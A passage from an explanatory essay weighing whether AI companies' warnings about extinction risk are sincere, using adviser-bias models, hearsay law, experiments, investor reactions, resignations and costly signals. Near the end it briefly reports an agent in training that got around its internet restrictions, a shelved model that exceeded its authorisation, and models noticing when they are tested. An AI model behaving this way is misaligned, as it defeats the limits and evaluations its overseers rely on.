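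How much an adviser knows also matters. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser with similar goals but less information, one with better information but a stronger bias, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the other adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she eventually replaces the better-informed adviser with the less biased one. People face a similar choice between AI companies, which know most about their own models, and outsiders, who know less but don't profit from selling them.

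In Letterie and Swank's model, the leader knows which way her adviser leans. A listener who is wrong about this can badly misjudge a warning. A villager who mistook the barrier salesman for the hotel owner would raise his estimate of the danger to 51%, when he should raise it only to 6%.

### Statements against interest in court

American law has a rule for people like the hotel owner. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof that its content is true. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker can't testify, for example because they have died. The statement must have gone so strongly against the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. It might have cost them money, weakened a legal claim or exposed them to prosecution.

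People rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true, so under this rule a court could accept a dead shopkeeper's note admitting that he owed a supplier $5,000. The rule would not cover a note claiming that the supplier owed him $5,000, because plenty of people would write that whether or not it was true.

The rule is stricter about confessions. In a criminal case, a side that relies on a statement that exposed the speaker to prosecution needs other evidence that the statement is trustworthy. Otherwise a defendant's friend could claim that a dead man had confessed to the crime.

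In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a statement that hurt the speaker. The police had caught a man carrying cocaine, and he admitted this but said the drugs belonged to someone else. The admission damaged him, but blaming another person might have earned him a lighter sentence. Warnings from companies can have the same structure. If a company announces that the next generation of AI could be catastrophic and that it is the most responsible company to build it, at most the first claim is against its interest, and that claim does not make the second more credible.

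The rule is also a better guide to sincerity than to accuracy. The shopkeeper knew whether he owed the money, so if he was honest, he was almost certainly right. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether a future AI will escape human control. A warning that seriously harms the speaker's own interests is good evidence against reporting bias, but the speaker may still have a knowledge bias.

### How listeners react in experiments

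People seem to give more credence to speakers who argue against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 by attributing the same arguments to either a criminal or a prosecutor. When the criminal argued that the law should be softer on criminals, he was not at all persuasive. When he argued that it should be tougher, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, although people had far less respect for him.

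Eagly, Wood and Chaiken found in 1978 that a speaker changed more minds by taking a position that listeners didn't expect from someone with his background or in front of his audience. If listeners could explain the speaker's position by his career or by a wish to please the crowd, they had less reason to think the facts had led him to it.

In both experiments, the researchers made the speaker's interests obvious. A warning is harder to judge when it might help a company in one way and harm it in another.

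Doctors also take a source's interests into account. Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how well each trial had been run and whether its summary named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named no funder. The doctors could tell which trials were well run and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the NIH had.

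The doctors discounted the company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trial was well or badly run. If a doctor could see everything about a trial, its funding would hardly matter, just as the salesman's commission stops mattering once the geologist has inspected the crack. But a short summary leaves a lot out, and the company might have run other trials without reporting the results, so some discount was reasonable even for the best trials. The experiment cannot show whether the discount was the right size, because the drugs did not exist and no one could test them.

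## What AI builders gain and lose by warning

In the avalanche example, the villagers could learn almost nothing from the warning of a man who sold barriers, but a great deal from that of a man who owned a hotel. An AI company has both men's incentives. Fear of AI could help it raise money and get the rules it wants, but could also bring bans, lawsuits and lost customers. How much people can learn from its warnings depends on which of these effects its leaders expect to be larger.

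| Who hears the warning | How it could help the company | How it could hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They think a dangerous technology must be powerful, and so valuable | They fear that pauses will cut profits, which makes it harder to list on a stock market |
| Lawmakers | They pass rules that small rivals can't afford, or pay less attention to present harms | They stop companies from training models or building data centres |
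| Courts | Shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company told them about | Anyone who sues can quote the warning to show that the company knew |
| Customers and voters | They expect the product to work well | They come to fear or hate it |
| Recruits and officials | They trust a company that seems responsible | They refuse to have anything to do with it |

### Danger as advertising

The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies need people to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful because they have spent vast sums on it and may never earn the money back. In his view, nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the human race. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. The buyers he describes infer that AI is useful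 because it is dangerous, which reverses the argument that anything so useful must be dangerous.

The AI scientist Andrew Ng lists several more incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Frightening statements are an easy way to get publicity, and they let a company present itself as the saviour with a safe product. Ng has also seen people start with mild warnings, receive praise and attention, and become more alarmist over time, partly because they feel they have to stay consistent. Those people may believe what they say, in which case the incentive has given them a knowledge bias rather than a reason to lie.

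In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) likewise argues that stories of escaped AI agents impress investors and get companies into the news. Marx considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat.

The suspicion that warnings can serve as advertising is older than the current warnings about AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating its sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to AI.

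Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarmist and promotional, whether or not the speaker intends it. He does not claim that the danger is fake. If he is right, a listener should give the warning less weight as evidence, but has no reason to think AI is safer than before.

His own research also suggests a limit to the marketing argument. He has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, which sell it as a way to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or get help with a eulogy. If fear of extinction sold chatbots to ordinary people, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* concludes that the message works for raising money but scares consumers, so the argument applies mostly to investors.

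Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a slick report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks an AI company that believed its own warnings would stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, and that one that didn't believe them would be frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

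But people who believe a technology is dangerous don't always stop building it. They may think somebody worse would build it anyway, or they may want the money too much. One of Newport's readers replied that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and carried on. So an AI company that keeps building may be reckless or greedy and still believe its own warnings.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

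Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of future disasters protects companies from rules about today's problems. Cigarette makers and the nuclear industry played down the dangers of their products, but he thinks AI executives have found that emphasizing the dangers of theirs works better.

In 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes. Those problems seem minor compared with the end of civilisation. If only the makers can control such a dangerous technology, politicians have to leave much of that control to them. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later,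 according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

The order of events fits his argument, but governments had other reasons to want a weaker law, such as the fear that strict rules would drive companies away. The final Act also contained duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not. So concern about future dangers may have added some rules for the companies that were warning about those dangers.

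### Rules that keep competitors out

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how companies can get a regulator's help while appearing to serve the public. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he wrote it. Industry and labour want "protection from competition", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025).

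Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was evil. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Few politicians would pass a law to help bootleggers, so the bootleggers needed the Baptists' support.

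In AI, academics and campaigners could play the Baptists and large companies the bootleggers. Suppose a new rule requires safety tests that cost $20 million a year. Anthropic could easily pay for them, since it had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A startup with sales of $10 million would have to close.

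Some financial analysts saw self-interest in Amodei's call for a slowdown. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), said that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage and shape regulation, and could use it to prevent competition. In LBC's *Tech stocks fall after calls for AI development to slow*, Ben Barringer of Quilter Cheviot suggested that Amodei might want controls that benefit Anthropic. He also thought Amodei wanted to look like a good steward of investors' money before the company went public.

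A company's actions on a particular bill are better evidence than its statements about regulation in general. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most small companies would have been exempt, and a large company that wanted to burden small rivals had little reason to like it.

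Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Meta, whose leaders had not signed, opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

Someone can fear extinction and still think a bill is badly written, so the opposition does not prove that the signatories were insincere. But it does suggest that their general calls for regulation committed them to little. It also fits Luria's suspicion that large companies want rules they can shape themselves. Anthropic's position is harder to explain this way, because the bill would have applied to Anthropic and spared its smallest rivals. All of this evidence comes from one bill, which is a small sample.

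### A fear older than the companies

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call the extinction warnings a corporate publicity stunt. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he said researchers had these concerns decades ago, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

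Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime campaigners against building superintelligence, make the same point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

The companies therefore did not invent the fear, but they could still profit from it. Toothpaste makers similarly make money by reminding people about tooth decay, which is a real problem.

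Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people can learn little about how a superintelligence would behave from an executive's motives, and should examine the technology instead. Ng, who thinks the danger is science fiction, agrees that motives are hard to guess and that arguments should be judged on their merits. But motives matter when a company asks people to trust results that only its staff have seen.

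Most technology companies played down the risk of extinction, which would be surprising if warning of it were good for business. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Defenders of the marketing argument can reply that these companies already made plenty of money from other products, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to pay for years of losses. That is plausible, but the French startup Mistral also needed investors and did not warn them about extinction.

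### Warnings and the need for money

If companies warn to raise money, they should warn more strongly when they need it. Altman's record gives this idea mixed support. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2023, investors were much keener on AI. He signed the extinction statement that year, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, when he addressed Congress he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity and left out extinction. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention the possibility.

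Altman may have warned less because he no longer needed fear to attract money, which would support the marketing argument. But he may instead have become more optimistic, or found that investors and politicians disliked the subject. Amodei's record fits the argument less well. In October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how much good AI could do.

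In 2026 Amodei and Altman both warned loudly again, although money had never been easier to raise. Anthropic's upcoming public offering could explain Amodei's timing, but so could the attack on Hugging Face. The attack also explains why Altman spoke up in the same week that he ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. A better test would compare everything many executives said with the dates when their companies sought funding.

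### How investors reacted

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on a Saturday, and on Monday 14 September shares in AI companies fell. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD closed down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that Intel lost 6% and that SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost 11%.

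The warnings were probably not the only reason tech stocks fell. Mint's *US market crash* noted that investors also expected the US central bank to raise interest rates that week, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported worries that companies were spending too much on AI. Altman's decision not to list OpenAI that year may have hurt SoftBank in particular. IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reported that shares in some software companies rose, perhaps because slower progress would give them more time before AI could replace their products.

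The falls suggest that investors saw a slowdown as bad for companies that supply the AI industry. They are much weaker evidence about Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares at the time. Barringer expected Anthropic's revenue to hold up because customers already wanted more AI than the companies could supply. Investors were also reacting to a proposal to build AI more slowly, so the falls do not show how they would respond to a warning about extinction alone.

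Anthropic warned investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale. It wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a single catastrophe. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

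American companies must disclose such risks when they sell shares to the public, so a company that thought extinction very unlikely might mention it anyway to protect itself from lawsuits. The finance professor Jay Ritter said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. But because these pages serve a legal purpose, they are also an unlikely place for advertising.

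Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. In November, Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but demand was strong enough for it to sell about 980 million at $83. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price.

The sale shows that a company can warn about extinction and still raise an enormous amount of money. But the warnings may not have helped, since Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% in one quarter, which would attract investors to almost any company. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised if Amodei had not given the warnings.

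Anthropic's high share price is also poor evidence that investors thought the warnings were false. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and an 80% chance that it makes Anthropic hugely profitable. Selling his shares would not protect him, because whatever he bought instead would be just as worthless to him if he were dead. He can therefore ignore the 20% when he compares investments.

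### Voters, officials and courts

Axios reported in 2026 that only 26% of the 1,000 voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. It also reported that several AI chief executives privately worried that public hostility could produce a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. The poll does not show how much of the hostility came from warnings about extinction, since voters also worry about their jobs and bills. But the executives' fears are useful evidence about motives, because people act on the consequences they expect. If those who warned in September shared these fears, they thought warning was risky.

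Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, makes a similar argument. Politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. He concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. The political response is a good reason to doubt that the warnings helped the companies, but they could still have been meant as marketing, since advertising campaigns sometimes fail.

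Anthropic's reputation for caution has not won it much favour in Washington either. Nolan writes that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, because it would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump was punishing that refusal rather than a warning about extinction, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also complained that AI executives were scaring the public.

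The warnings have also created legal trouble. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the non-profits cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's 25% estimate. Even if the non-profits lose, other executives may say less.

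Reassuring the public carries legal risks too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Executives, employees and outsiders

Whether a warning serves the interests of an AI company's head depends on its content. The head of a company risks little by saying that AI will be immensely powerful and that their own company is the careful one, and investors may like to hear it. Such a warning is close to the barrier salesman's. It is much harder to see how a company would profit from asking to build more slowly under outside inspection, especially Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. A listener should therefore take Amodei's call for a slowdown more seriously than a general statement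 that AI is dangerous.

Even that call might serve his interests, because if every company slows down equally, the leading ones stay ahead. Amodei also risks less by speaking out than most chief executives do, because outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. On the day of the listing, he repeated that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its models safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

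Employees who own shares have the same financial interest as their company, but they also have to think about their jobs. A researcher at Anthropic who warns about extinction is agreeing with the chief executive, so the warning takes less courage than it would at Nvidia.

People who have left a company no longer need to please it, though they may still own its shares. Kantrowitz thinks speaking out is good marketing for them, because it can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI. He adds that this doesn't make their warnings wrong.

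Academics usually have no AI model to sell, but they compete for grants and attention. Ng points out that some people hope to build businesses that help AI companies comply with new rules, and he accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047 of this conflict of interest.

Campaigners depend on alarm more than anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and an organisation that campaigns against AI would lose its purpose if people stopped worrying. Their warnings alone are therefore weak evidence, and a listener should look at their arguments instead. But the marketing argument doesn't apply to campaigners, because they are trying to stop the industry.

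### Who gains from reassurance

People who dismiss the danger also have interests, often simpler ones. Nvidia's revenue grew from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion in one financial year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*, mostly because companies were racing to build better AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a financial interest in that race continuing, so people should take very little reassurance from him when he calls the fears unfounded.

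Investors who own shares in chip makers or AI companies have the same reason to play down the danger. Those who own software companies might gain from a slowdown. Nvidia took part in a $26 billion private investment in Anthropic, so Huang and Amodei both make money if Anthropic grows, even though they disagree about the danger.

Companies that publish open models, which anyone can download and change, have a particular reason to fear strict rules. They can't take a model back once people have copied it, so a law that made them responsible for its later use could end their business. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 fitted both this interest and Zuckerberg's stated view that fears about AI are overblown. Zuckerberg evidently thought such warnings were bad for business as early as 2014. The journalist Cade Metz reports that he tried that year to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't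 want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

Ng is open about strongly favouring open-source AI, which helps readers judge his criticism of people who want to regulate it. Governments can have a stake too. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and China, which is trying to catch up, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

A warning is more informative when it comes from someone who used to reassure people. In 2023 Nadella was not at all worried about human-level AI, but in September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Microsoft sells AI and has a lot to lose if progress slows. But several of his competitors had already agreed with Amodei by then, so he had less to lose by joining them than he would have had by speaking first.

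## What resignations, pauses and withheld products add to words

Nadella risked little by endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown. Quitting a well-paid job or keeping a finished product off the market costs more than making a statement. Such an action is a costly signal if only a sincere person would accept the loss.

### When a cost separates the sincere from the rest

Suppose an AI company has had an accident and could stop work for a month. If it really fears a worse accident, the pause is worth $5 billion to it. If it only wants to look careful, the good publicity is worth $1 billion.

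A pause is evidence that a company is worried only if it costs more than a company pretending to be worried would pay. For example, if a pause costs $500 million, both companies would pause, so the pause wouldn't distinguish them. At $3 billion, only the worried company would pause. At $6 billion, even the worried company would keep working. A trillion-dollar company that is only pretending can pay a great deal.

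Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these costs by when they fall and whether the sender's later conduct changes them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four types to AI:

| | The sender pays in any case | The price depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
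| Paid now | Sunk cost, such as building a facility for testing models | Reducible cost, such as investing in models that are easier to interpret |
| Paid later | Installment cost, such as years of outside verification | Tied hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

A reducible cost works like a deposit that the sender can earn back by keeping their word. With tied hands, the sender incurs a cost only if they break their promise.

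A case study in *Decoding Intentions* credits Anthropic with an installment cost for holding back an early version of Claude and accepting the lost revenue. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board when it was published, so she was praising a rival of the company she helped oversee.

Quek also tested in experiments how credible people find each type of signal. High-cost signals of all four types were more convincing than cost-free ones. Low-cost signals were not, except those with reducible costs. The experiments measured what people believe, which may differ from what they should believe, but participants' general scepticism about small costs seems sensible.

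### What giving up a million dollars shows

Suppose a researcher will receive $1 million of stock if she stays at her company. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI ruins everything, in which case the money will be worthless. The stock is therefore worth 80% of $1 million to her, or $800,000.

A colleague who puts the chance of ruin at 1% values the same stock at $990,000. It is worth $750,000 at the 25% Amodei gave in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Even at 70%, the stock is worth $300,000, and more if the owner can sell it and spend the money before the disaster.

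An employee who resigns over existential risk must think that taking part is wrong or that her leaving will do some good. Fear for her own life is no reason to resign, because she would be in just as much danger without the job.

Suppose she would give up $5 million to avoid taking part in something certain to end in ruin, and proportionately less if ruin is less likely. At a 20% risk, she would give up $1 million to stay out of it, which is more than the $900,000 the stock is worth, so she leaves. At a 10% risk, she would give up only $500,000, so she stays. Someone with a stricter conscience, who would give up $50 million rather than $5 million, would leave at a risk of only 2%.

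A resignation is good evidence that the person resigning cares about the danger and doesn't think it negligible. But outsiders can't tell from it how high she thinks the risk is, so it hardly helps them choose between an estimate of 5% and one of 50%.

### Three researchers who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He told the New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he soon added that Google had acted very responsibly. He probably gave up little by leaving, since he also said it was time to retire, and Google had bought his company for $44 million ten years earlier. He gained a worldwide audience, but his 2024 Nobel Prize was for much older research and so was not a reward for the warning.

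The warning may have been harder for Hinton than the resignation. He was criticising the technology that had made him famous, and he told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his stock was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned stock and would not do so.

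Kokotajlo seems to have kept the money, but he didn't know he would when he refused. If he thought he had an even chance of keeping it, he accepted an expected loss of $850,000 for the right to speak. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. He later founded the AI Futures Project, and its forecasts made him much better known than he had been at OpenAI.

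Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months. Employees receive their first stock after six months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he left with none. He would have reached six months at about the time Anthropic sold its shares to the public. He said the money barely affected his decision. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He still owns OpenAI stock, so his warning could cost him money there too.

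Anyone who resigns gives up stock they would have earned later. Coxon is unusual because he could have received some of it by waiting two months. Mills notes that researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon had presumably received theirs.

Coxon became famous in return. More than 125 million people or accounts had viewed his post by the time Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* appeared. Speaking out doesn't have to end a career in AI research either. Joe Benton, a teammate of Coxon's on their school mathematics team, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August and then gave a similar warning.

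Some AI enthusiasts suspect that Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plan to get regulations that favour the biggest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he said he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly spread his statements, which explains some of his fame, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. But he gave up the stock either way, and he suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary, which would be an odd suggestion from someone working for the biggest companies.

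Coxon's claims were more modest than the headlines about him. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also rejects the word "whistleblower", because he revealed no company secrets. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere when he said his colleagues were afraid. He could still have misjudged how afraid they were, or they could be wrong about AI.

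### Pauses and shelved models

Companies can also act on their warnings by delaying training or not selling a model. How much such a step shows depends on whether it was costly, whether the company chose it freely, and whether outsiders can verify it.

| Step in 2026 | Costly | Voluntary | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | Moderately | Yes, but after serious incidents | Mostly on OpenAI's word |
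| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably very | Apparently | The delay is, the reason isn't |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Slightly | Yes, but after serious incidents | Mostly on Anthropic's word |
| Both promise to admit outside evaluators | Potentially | Yes | Yes, if the evaluators can publish |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No, it avoids a cost | Yes | Yes |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

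In late September OpenAI began another, wider pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in training had got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It promised to resume only when it was confident in new safeguards.

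These pauses took up time that OpenAI could have used to get ahead of its rivals, although it kept selling its existing models. But almost any software company would stop to find the fault if its product had broken into somebody else's servers, if only to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but they are very little evidence of how likely its leaders think AI is to kill everyone.

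Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, probably cost more, because a leading model earns much of its money before a rival overtakes it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. That is a safety problem, but it also makes the model a worse product, since few businesses want an agent that enters systems they told it to leave alone.

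Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). An environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises a task. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing this. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* says more broadly that chief executives called for a slowdown while their companies kept releasing new models.

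Altman also said OpenAI had delayed its own share sale because of safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Delaying a sale can be expensive for a company that needs money, but investors were also worried about AI spending that autumn, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. By November OpenAI was considering a listing the following year.

Companies don't always hold products back by choice. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. But Anthropic appears to have decided for itself in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* opens with that case.

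The promise to admit outside evaluators could be the most informative of these steps, because evaluators with the access of employees could check the companies' other claims. They might also find something embarrassing, so a company with a lot to hide would want to keep them out. But the promise is much less informative if the company chooses friendly evaluators or can stop them from publishing. Two months after making the promise, Altman still questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understood each other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

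### A promise that became expensive to keep

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge was a tied-hands commitment, and the only penalty for breaking it was damage to Anthropic's reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two reasons such commitments fail. The paper is about how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both reasons also apply to companies.

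A company may abandon a pledge to pause because it has become much more powerful, so that a penalty that once seemed large now looks small beside what it could gain. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, when it made its pledge, and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today, so a pause would have cost it over a hundred times as much revenue as before. A company may also abandon a pledge because its leaders have changed or now want something different. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these, if either, happened at Anthropic. Its leaders might instead have concluded that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead.

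Whatever the reason, the reversal should affect how people judge Anthropic's newer promises. Mint reports that by September Anthropic was describing steps to put safety first whenever it conflicted with speed, which sounds a lot like the pledge it had dropped seven months earlier.

Anthropic has meanwhile made commitments that would make it harder to pause. Business Today reports that it has agreed to spend more than $70 billion on computing in the next 12 months, and more than $450 billion by 2030. A long pause would leave it paying for data centres with much less money coming in. These contracts are also a costly signal that Anthropic expects to keep building.

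### A warning under legal liability

Anthropic has now put its warning in a prospectus, a legal document that describes to investors what could go wrong. The State of AI argues that this gives the warning more weight, because Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells investors there, whereas its earlier talk of extinction carried little risk and helped its image as the careful company. According to Anthropic (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission declared the company's registration statement effective on 18 November.

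But while this liability lets shareholders sue Anthropic for leaving out a danger, they could hardly sue it for mentioning one that never arrived. Nor could anyone sue after human extinction. So the sentence about existential risk adds little to what Amodei had already said without legal risk.

The filing's more specific admissions deserve more weight. Hindustan Times quotes its statement that models may notice when Anthropic is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This concerns products Anthropic already sells, and outside researchers can investigate it. CBS News also reports the company's warning that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

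In its prospectus, Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" but gives no figure. It said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. A yearly figure in the prospectus would have been a better signal, because Anthropic would have been liable if it was false and readers could have compared it with the next year's.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

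Newport objected that an AI company that believed its own warnings would stop building AI. This assumes that its leaders would give up nearly everything to reduce the danger, and that stopping would reduce it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

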